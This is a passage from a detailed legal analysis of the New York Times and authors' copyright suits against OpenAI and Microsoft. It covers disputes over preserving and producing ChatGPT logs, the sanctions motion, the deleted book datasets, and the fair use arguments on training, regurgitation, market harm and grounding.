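OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. After compression, only limited details such as the date remain searchable. OpenAI would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions the Times.

In January 2025 the News Plaintiffs asked Judge Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs, including those that contained their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the relevant conversations. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, and it applied to users worldwide, including in Europe. OpenAI said it did not possess or control the logs of its enterprise customers.

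OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation and a "dangerous precedent", according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). After Judge Wang declined to reconsider, OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that she had threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. Stein kept the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The order only stopped OpenAI from destroying conversations and did not give the plaintiffs access to them. Still, users who had deleted chats and expected them to be erased had reason to object.

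The two sides agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites the News Plaintiffs had named, most of them small news sites and aggregators. The agreement did not change the general duty of parties to a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence.

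### Twenty million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and the two sides first argued about how many. In May 2025 the plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, which it said was "surely more than enough", according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs asked the judge for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's number. In August they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to decompress them and remove identifying details.

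In October the News Plaintiffs asked for the whole sample, and when OpenAI refused, they said it had "reneged" on a deal. In its objection to Judge Stein, OpenAI (2025) denied this, saying it had agreed only to create a sample in which the parties could look for relevant conversations. It proposed to find these with search terms and software that detects strings of words shared with the plaintiffs' articles. For all other conversations, the plaintiffs would get metadata, such as automatic labels for the type of conversation. The News Plaintiffs and their expert had earlier estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant in this narrow sense, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

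On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing in a letter quoted by Willison (2025) that no court would let people suing Google dig through the email of tens of millions of Gmail users without first narrowing the search. The News Plaintiffs (2025) answered that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext". On 3 December she refused to change the order, and the next day she told OpenAI to give the Class Plaintiffs the same logs.

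She reasoned that conversations reproducing an article were relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, and that all other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI wanted all the harmless ways people use ChatGPT to count in its favour, so the plaintiffs were entitled to examine them. Under OpenAI's proposal, the plaintiffs would have had to rely on OpenAI's labels for more than 99.99 percent of the sample.

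According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Judge Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards addressed them. The parties had narrowed the sample from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify them, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with them. She also doubted OpenAI's account of the negotiations, writing that if it had never meant to produce the entire sample, it should not have spent time and money de-identifying all of it.

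Judge Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a Second Circuit case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein found the privacy interest weaker than in that case because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

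OpenAI's better argument was that de-identification, which removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, does not make an account of someone's finances or immigration troubles any less private. Judge Wang had herself refused to make the Times hand over its employees' conversations with ChatExplorer, an internal tool that uses OpenAI's models. The Times had claimed a reporter's privilege over those logs, but some ChatGPT users are presumably journalists too, and they had no lawyer in court. The judges protect such people mostly by limiting who can read the logs, since much of the private content may still be in them.

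The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in its first production, on 15 December 2025. Judge Wang estimated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI, which had described its redactions as "intentionally robust", supplied a more readable version on 22 January, a week before fact discovery closed. The News Plaintiffs say that even this version hid many of their own names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their work.

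### Project Giraffe and 88 million older logs

In late January 2026 the plaintiffs questioned John Vincent "Vinnie" Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given sworn statements about how hard the logs were to search. He was a Rule 30(b)(6) witness, someone a company chooses and must prepare to testify on its behalf. According to Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026), his topics concerned regurgitation and "Project Giraffe", OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. Three days later the News Plaintiffs asked the judge for the project's test results and a collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations.

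On 9 March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce that collection and another of 10 million. She also found that Monaco was not properly prepared for his deposition and that the pattern of objections and answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The plaintiffs got at least three and a half more hours to question him, according to MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026).

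The 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They therefore show what the models produced without the filter. OpenAI had called the collections unrepresentative, incomplete and useless to the case. The News Plaintiffs concede that the collections contain no examples of grounding, so the sample of 20 million conversations remains their main evidence on it. The experts on both sides later examined the two sets, which total 108 million conversations.

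In May 2026 OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the 78 million logs had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, it had spent months fighting to withhold logs it had already made available. The News Plaintiffs, who accuse OpenAI of concealment, say that it either did not know the logs were there or had buried them there and kept quiet.

### The sanctions motion

The News Plaintiffs had already asked for sanctions over the logs in early 2026, and Judge Wang put off a decision in March. They filed a much broader motion on 9 July, after questioning Monaco again in April. It asks the court to:

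1. bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample for any purpose;
2. find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding on the News Plaintiffs' work and regurgitation of it;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
4. tell the jury about these findings and that it must follow them;
5. make OpenAI pay the lawyers' and experts' fees that its conduct caused.

They also want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and other newspapers, accused OpenAI of two years of misrepresentations about its ability to search, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The public copy of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders often can't read the evidence for the accusations.

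The motion alleges that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. It also alleges that OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, and billions of conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. Compression is the less serious charge, even though it involves the largest number, because compressed conversations still exist, though they are harder to search. OpenAI made the sample of 20 million conversations by decompressing stored logs.

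Some of the chosen conversations disappeared before OpenAI could produce them. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million, or 5 percent of the sample, because of continuing deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Those figures total roughly 1.7 million, a little less than the two million, or 10 percent, that the plaintiffs claim elsewhere in the motion. They say the replacements included too few conversations in which ChatGPT had used the web, which would make grounding look rarer than it was.

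If OpenAI deleted logs after 13 May 2025, it may have violated a direct order. Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether it had complied. According to the motion, OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and took no steps. This claim is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement, which the News Plaintiffs joined and which refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". Monaco may have been talking about only some of the data, but the redactions make it impossible to tell.

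The most serious charge is that OpenAI hid its ability to search. In May 2025 Monaco declared that OpenAI had no mechanism that "could search a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and that building one would be costly. According to the motion, OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023, had removed personal details from them and had tools to test them for regurgitation. It had also searched its API logs for the examples in the Times's Exhibit J shortly after the newspaper sued.

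Monaco's statement could be literally true, because a tool that searches a prepared collection of 78 million conversations may not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. But the plaintiffs and the judge spent more than eight months on a sample without knowing that OpenAI already had a larger, de-identified collection. A later declaration, from August 2025, will be harder for Monaco to defend. In it he said that 20 million records was "far larger than any dataset I have previously scrubbed using this API". If OpenAI had already removed personal details from 78 million conversations, this is accurate only if someone else did the work or it was done with a different tool.

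In its mid-August opposition, OpenAI accused the news organisations of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It described the conduct at issue as routine discovery practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

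No ruling on the motion had become public by early December. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge can order measures to repair any harm the loss caused, but can presume that the missing material was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from its opponent. OpenAI can point out that users chose to delete many of the missing conversations. The plaintiffs cite the alleged misstatements about searching as proof of intent, and also invoke separate rules on disobeying court orders and withholding information. If they win the first sanction, OpenAI will lose a large part of its evidence that regurgitation is rare. The News Plaintiffs would still use the sample themselves, but only to show how the products work and use their articles.

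### The deleted book datasets

The authors' dispute concerns two training datasets, books1 and books2, which contained books from LibGen. OpenAI deleted them in 2022, the year before the first suit. According to Judge Wang, as quoted by Legal Reader, these are the only training datasets that OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

OpenAI first said it had deleted the book files because of "non-use". When the authors asked for more detail, it claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made for legal advice. In 2025, it then withdrew the "non-use" explanation, saying its reasons were privileged, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025).

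On 24 November 2025 Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege through its own conduct. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* gives her three grounds: OpenAI had disclosed a reason it later claimed was privileged, it had made its privilege claims a "moving target", and it had put its good faith in question by denying wilful infringement. She ordered OpenAI to produce its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion, along with internal references to LibGen that it had withheld, and to let the authors question the lawyers. She had read some of the messages and thought they were probably relevant to wilfulness, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). But she did not apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

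OpenAI objected that deleting the datasets had nothing to do with its alleged use of the books to train models years earlier, according to MLex's *OpenAI objects to order finding book deletion conversations aren't privileged* (2025). On 6 February 2026 Judge Stein set aside the whole order. His *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) held that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege". Saying that nobody was using a dataset gives a reason for deleting it without revealing legal advice. He also found that although OpenAI's position on the reasons had shifted, it had never changed its position on whether the legal advice was privileged. He rejected the good-faith ground too. If denying wilfulness were enough to waive privilege, few defendants accused of wilful infringement could keep their lawyers' advice confidential.

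The ruling makes it harder for the authors to learn why OpenAI deleted the files. At least one possible explanation would help the company. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California case about another AI developer, Judge William Alsup criticised Anthropic for permanently keeping pirated books in a general library. Deleting such books after training would at least avoid that criticism, but it would not address the authors' separate claim over the original downloads.

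In July 2026 the Class Plaintiffs planned to file their own motion over the destroyed book data before the summary judgment motions, according to a footnote in the News Plaintiffs' filing. No such motion had been reported by early December. To win one, they would probably have to show that OpenAI should have expected a lawsuit in 2022, because the duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party should expect to be sued. The lawyers' messages might show whether OpenAI should have expected one, but the Class Plaintiffs cannot read them.

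The plaintiffs had more success with the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which had emerged in Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Judge Wang granted their request for it in her 9 March order, though Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI had to hand over only portions.

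## Fair use: the two sides' cases and the evidence on each disputed point

In their September 2026 briefs, the two sides agree on much of how OpenAI built its models. They disagree about whether the judge should assess each act of copying separately, what counts as harm under the law, and how to interpret the evidence of copied text and lost readers.

Class Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI took books from pirate sites to avoid paying for them, then trained its models on the authors' prose so that anyone could produce a competing book in minutes. They ask for judgment on 194 works, from literary fiction to biography. They say OpenAI could have paid, because AI companies already license books for training.

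The news organisations say the defendants copied their archives to build products that answer the questions readers used to bring to news sites. According to PPC Land, they seek liability in a 92-page brief for copying at five stages: acquisition, training, grounding, output and one that is redacted. Kint (2026), who runs a publishers' trade group that includes the Times, thinks the redacted stage involves copies passed between OpenAI and Microsoft (*AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*). The public version of the brief describes one acquisition in detail, in which OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007 under a licence limited to non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

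OpenAI (2026) argues that pretraining extracts patterns of language and facts about the world, which nobody owns, and that its models almost never show users the text they were trained on. It says the plaintiffs have not lost sales or readers. Microsoft (2026) compares language models to search engines and home video recording, which rights owners also tried to stop, and calls the source of a training copy "incidental".

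### The decisions that bind Judge Stein

Judge Stein must follow Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent, but he can choose whether to follow rulings by trial judges elsewhere. The two decisions most helpful to OpenAI come from trial judges in California, and the Times argues that the higher courts' precedents should control instead, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

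| Decision | Court | What the defendant did | Fair use? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texaco (1994) | Second Circuit | Photocopied journal articles for its researchers | No | Yes |
| Google Books (2015) | Second Circuit | Scanned millions of books and showed short snippets in search results | Yes | Yes |
| TVEyes (2018) | Second Circuit | Recorded television broadcasts and let clients watch clips | No | Yes |
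| Warhol (2023) | Supreme Court | Licensed a portrait based on a photograph to a magazine | No, on the purpose of the use | Yes |
| Internet Archive (2024) | Second Circuit | Lent complete scans of books free of charge | No | Yes |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025) | Delaware trial court | Trained a legal search tool on a rival's material | No | No |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | California trial court | Trained models on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Yes for training, no for the pirated library | No |
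| Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | California trial court | Trained models on books from pirate sites | Yes, on the evidence in that case | No |

In the Ross case, the judge found that both the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market favoured Thomson Reuters, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. But the case is a weaker guide to ChatGPT than Bartz or Kadrey, because Ross's tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own research service and found existing court opinions for lawyers without writing new text. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, and in September 2026 the authors still cited the trial court's ruling without citing an appellate decision. OpenAI counted only Bartz and Kadrey as rulings on training a language model on copyrighted books.

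### Is a pirated download a use of its own?

Class Plaintiffs say that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and that two others, Benjamin Mann and Chris Hallacy, later downloaded more through file-sharing software. Their complaint places the downloads in 2018 and 2019, but the number of books is redacted. They also say that OpenAI called the resulting datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and renamed them "Books1" and "Books2" in its published paper on GPT-3. OpenAI accepts that it used LibGen books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but says it used none for the later models in the case.

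The authors want the judge to consider the downloads separately from the training. They rely on the Supreme Court's instruction in Warhol to analyse each use of a work separately, and on Judge Alsup's opinion in Bartz. Alsup wrote that a person who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop", even if that person immediately uses the copy to train a model and then discards it.

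OpenAI replies that downloading was only a step towards training. The plaintiffs in Google Books also asked the Second Circuit to judge the scanning on its own, but the court considered why Google scanned the books. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria took the same approach to Meta's downloads from LibGen and reasoned that the downloading was transformative because the training was.

Google Books binds Judge Stein, but it doesn't settle whether a good purpose excuses an illegal source, because Google scanned books that libraries had lent it. The authors' best Second Circuit authority is Texaco, where the court held that an oil company's research purpose did not by itself excuse its archive of photocopied articles. That case isn't a close match either, since Texaco's scientists kept the articles to read, which is what the publishers sold them for.

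The parties also dispute how OpenAI used the books it downloaded. OpenAI says it downloaded them solely for pretraining and, unlike Anthropic, built no general library. The authors say it also used some of them for other purposes, which are redacted in the public brief. If they can prove that, Kadrey helps OpenAI less, because Chhabria found that training was Meta's only purpose.

On market harm, OpenAI argues that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand, and that one lost sale per title is trivial. That is true of one company's purchases, but courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same. In *Internet Archive*, the Second Circuit found it self-evident that widespread free copying of whole books would damage the market. OpenAI would limit the comparison to other companies copying for transformative purposes, which works only if the judge treats downloading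 and training as a single use.

### Is training transformative?

A use is transformative if it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. In Warhol, the Supreme Court treated this as a matter of degree that courts must weigh against the commercial nature of the use. It warned above all against copies that substitute for the original. The Court rejected the Warhol foundation's defence because the portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose, illustrating a magazine article about the musician Prince.

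OpenAI says people read books for their content, whereas it used them to model language in general. Part of its evidence is that, during pretraining, it measures success mainly by how well the model predicts text outside its training data, rather than the training text itself. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative. OpenAI also cites the Second Circuit's 2025 decision in *Romanova v. Amilus*, which recognised that copying can be justified when it gives the public a valuable service without access to the copy.

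The authors respond that Bartz and Kadrey lacked evidence that the developers meant to compete with writers, and they have found such evidence at OpenAI. Tarun Gogineni, whom the company hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing, called the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025 he posted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of George R.R. Martin's series, one of the works at issue. The authors also quote an internal presentation saying that the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text.

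The posts are vivid but late. OpenAI released the last model in the case in 2024, and one of Gogineni's posts was about GPT-5, which the case does not cover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a warning in May 2020, shortly before the company released GPT-3. The warning's wording is redacted, and predicting that a product will displace writers is different from building it to displace them. Still, the authors need only show a real dispute about purpose to keep OpenAI from winning the point without a trial.

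Class Plaintiffs also rely on one of Judge Stein's own rulings. In a 2001 case about a BBC broadcast that used a copyrighted song, he wrote that "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would weigh against fair use. Class Plaintiffs say that OpenAI and Microsoft admit they could have built a working model without these particular books. OpenAI answers that it needed an enormous volume of text. Alsup had accepted this argument in Bartz, reasoning that if a developer needs a great many books, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using another.

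Google Books supports each side on this point. Google could have built a search engine without any given novel, and the court still allowed the copying. But Google had to copy a novel to make it searchable, while a language model can explain tax law without having been trained on *A Game of Thrones*.

### How often do the models reproduce text?

Experts for both sides searched real conversations and tried to extract text with their own prompts. The results below come from OpenAI's two briefs, including its account of what the plaintiffs' experts found.

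| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats for news articles | 24 verbatim passages, or 0.00012% of chats |
| The news organisations' experts searched chats for their own articles | Between 0.000002% for The Intercept and 0.00011% for the Times and Daily News group |
| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen news works | No regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs |
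| OpenAI's expert tried to extract 19 news works with over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of each work |
| Experts for the Times, Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts | Partial text from under 2.6% of works; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |
| OpenAI's expert searched 20 million chats for the authors' books | 14 passages, the longest 122 words |
| The authors' side searched 108 million chats | 31 passages |
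| The authors' expert used over 5.3 million prompts | Some text in 0.53% of attempts; the longest passage was 1,899 words |

In their searches of real chats, the opposing experts found such similar rates that it is hard to argue that people commonly use ChatGPT to read old articles or novels. OpenAI credits its safeguards, saying that it removes duplicate passages from training data, trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and runs a filter that checks outputs against sequences the models are likely to repeat. Most of the 108 million chats predate the filter, but the rate for books was no higher in that set. The experts' methods differed, however, so the comparison is inexact.

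The percentages depend on the denominator, which includes chats about recipes and computer code. The service is also very large, so if the sample is representative, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages from the News Plaintiffs' work. In their sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs dispute that the sample is representative, because of the deleted chats. In September they sought judgment on outputs against Microsoft alone, saying the claim against OpenAI had to wait for a ruling on the sanctions motion, according to PPC Land.

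The prompting experiments instead measure how much text a determined person could extract from the model. The plaintiffs' experts used settings and unreleased models that ChatGPT users cannot reach, so their results are weak evidence about normal use. But 2.6 percent of more than ten million works would be about a quarter of a million articles. An average also hides extreme cases, such as the long passages in the Times's Exhibit J. In March 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Wang for the prompts used to produce that exhibit and for permission to question the newspaper's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

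OpenAI compares these figures with Google Books, where Google won even though the plaintiffs' researchers had pieced together 16 percent of a book from snippets. The court gave Google credit for safeguards that kept the snippets from replacing the book, and OpenAI has a strong claim to the same credit. But the rarity of regurgitation helps OpenAI only against the charge that ChatGPT gives away copies, because the plaintiffs' other theories of harm do not require ChatGPT to reproduce any of their text.

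### Which market harm counts?

The Second Circuit said in Internet Archive that a defendant must prove that its use does not compete in the relevant market. OpenAI cites the same decision to argue that the copyright owner must first identify a market the law protects. The plaintiffs claim three kinds of loss: lost readers and sales, lost licence fees, and a fall in the value of human work in a market full of machine-written text.

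**Readers and sales.** OpenAI's economist Avi Goldfarb studied data on individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the news plaintiffs' sites. He had too little of this data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he used overall traffic instead. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts criticised his work but offered no measurement of their own. It adds that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and that over 95 percent of the Times articles at issue appeared before OpenAI existed.

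Goldfarb's study is much better evidence than the subscriber figures, because a newspaper can grow and still lose readers to ChatGPT. The publishers rely mainly on internal Microsoft figures showing that people clicked through to their sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, but the size of the drop is redacted. They also cite Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. That ratio shows how little traffic OpenAI returns, but not how many of its users would otherwise have visited the publishers' sites.

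For the books, OpenAI's economist Gregory Leonard compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' titles with sales of books OpenAI had not trained on and found no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence about these authors, most of whom are famous. It is weaker evidence about the unknown writers in the class they hope to represent, who cannot rely on readers searching for them by name.

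**Licence fees.** The authors count more than 120 public licensing deals between content providers and AI companies, and say the industry has committed well over $1 billion to books. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licensing revenue as harm because publishers already had a system for selling photocopying licences. OpenAI says the argument is circular, since every fair use deprives the owner of a possible fee. It relies on *Bill Graham Archives*, a 2006 Second Circuit decision that owners cannot claim fees for a transformative use. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the authors' theory. Since *Texaco* and *Bill Graham* both bind Judge Stein, his ruling on fees will probably depend on whether he finds OpenAI's use transformative.

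**Market dilution.** Under this theory, a flood of AI-written works harms the market for human works even if it copies no passage from them. Chhabria supported the theory in Kadrey, reasoning that a language model's romance novel replaces a human author's when a reader buys it instead. He ruled for Meta anyway because the plaintiffs had not proved any such harm. Alsup rejected the theory in Bartz, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

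OpenAI argues that Second Circuit law does not count market dilution as harm, because a new book that takes none of an author's expression is ordinary competition. Google Books partly supports this, since the court refused to count sales lost because a snippet had given a reader the fact they wanted. But that case concerned facts shown in search results, and the court did not have to decide how to treat a company that copies millions of books to build a tool that can write new ones.

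The evidence is also incomplete. Class Plaintiffs cite research finding that AI-written books have reached the top of Kindle categories and had a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written ones, but redactions cover most of the market figures. OpenAI says that several authors could not identify any ChatGPT output that had replaced their books. The news organisations calculate that OpenAI's software could write a million 500-word articles for about $6,800, less than a cent each. They point to "pink slime", low-quality sites that pose as local news, and in 2025 asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how such sites use its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For ‘Pink Slime’* (2025).

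The authors argue that OpenAI did not need their books to build a working model, which is in tension with their argument that copying the books caused a flood of competing AI-generated writing. If OpenAI could have built the model without the books, the flood might have come anyway. The authors answer that training on good books made the models write well enough to compete. That answer is more convincing for copyrighted books as a whole than for any one author's novels.

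In October 2026 the plaintiffs lost one piece of evidence on dilution, a study by the researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to strike it from the case, saying that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study and did not disclose the funding. The plaintiffs did not oppose the motion, and he struck both the study and an expert report based on it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. He did not rule on the dilution theory itself.

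The US government opposes that theory. In early September the Justice Department told the court that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers, according to Axios. The News Plaintiffs asked Judge Stein, who is not bound by the government's view, to give it "little weight". Several outside briefs also argue against the dilution theory. Rijo notes that OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings, including the government's, but none from the publishers' side.

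### Is grounding different from training?

OpenAI's Browse service turns a user's question into a search query and sends it to Bing, which returns links and short snippets. The model chooses which pages to open, takes relevant excerpts from them and writes an answer with links. OpenAI says users never see the excerpts and that the model limits how many words it takes from any source. It also says that for over 96 percent of the alleged copies, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the publisher's page.

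OpenAI again argues that its use is fair because facts are free for anyone to use. It reasons that if ChatGPT may tell someone when a hurricane will make landfall, it may make a temporary copy of an article to find out. The publishers reply that answering the question keeps readers away. They quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" rather than supply links, as reported in MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026).

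The publishers have a better case on harm from Browse than from pretraining, because Browse can use today's reporting while people still want to read it. OpenAI's point that most of the Times articles are decades old does not help it here. But the publishers still have to separate readers lost to copied expression from readers who only wanted a fact, since losing readers who only wanted a fact does not count under Google Books.

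OpenAI also claims an implied licence, meaning permission it could reasonably infer from the publishers' conduct. In March 2023 it announced the name of its browsing agent and explained how websites could block it through robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the agent. OpenAI relies on *Field v. Google*, a 2006 Nevada ruling that a website owner had permitted Google's stored copies by not opting out despite knowing how.

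Judge Stein does not have to follow that decision. In 2013, another judge in his court refused to infer a licence from robots.txt when The Associated Press sued Meltwater, a news-monitoring service. OpenAI says that judge wrongly assumed the file could only admit all crawlers or exclude them all, whereas OpenAI gave each of its agents a separate name. The argument covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the agent. It also depends on blocking having worked, which Ziff Davis disputes.

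The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, it thinks training was probably fair use but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. OpenAI denies that Browse reproduces pages. Google Books favours OpenAI if Browse's answers contain only facts in new words, but TVEyes is the closer precedent if they copy enough of an article's wording to replace it. In TVEyes, the Second Circuit accepted that a searchable archive of broadcasts was useful but would not let the company show clients the broadcasts.
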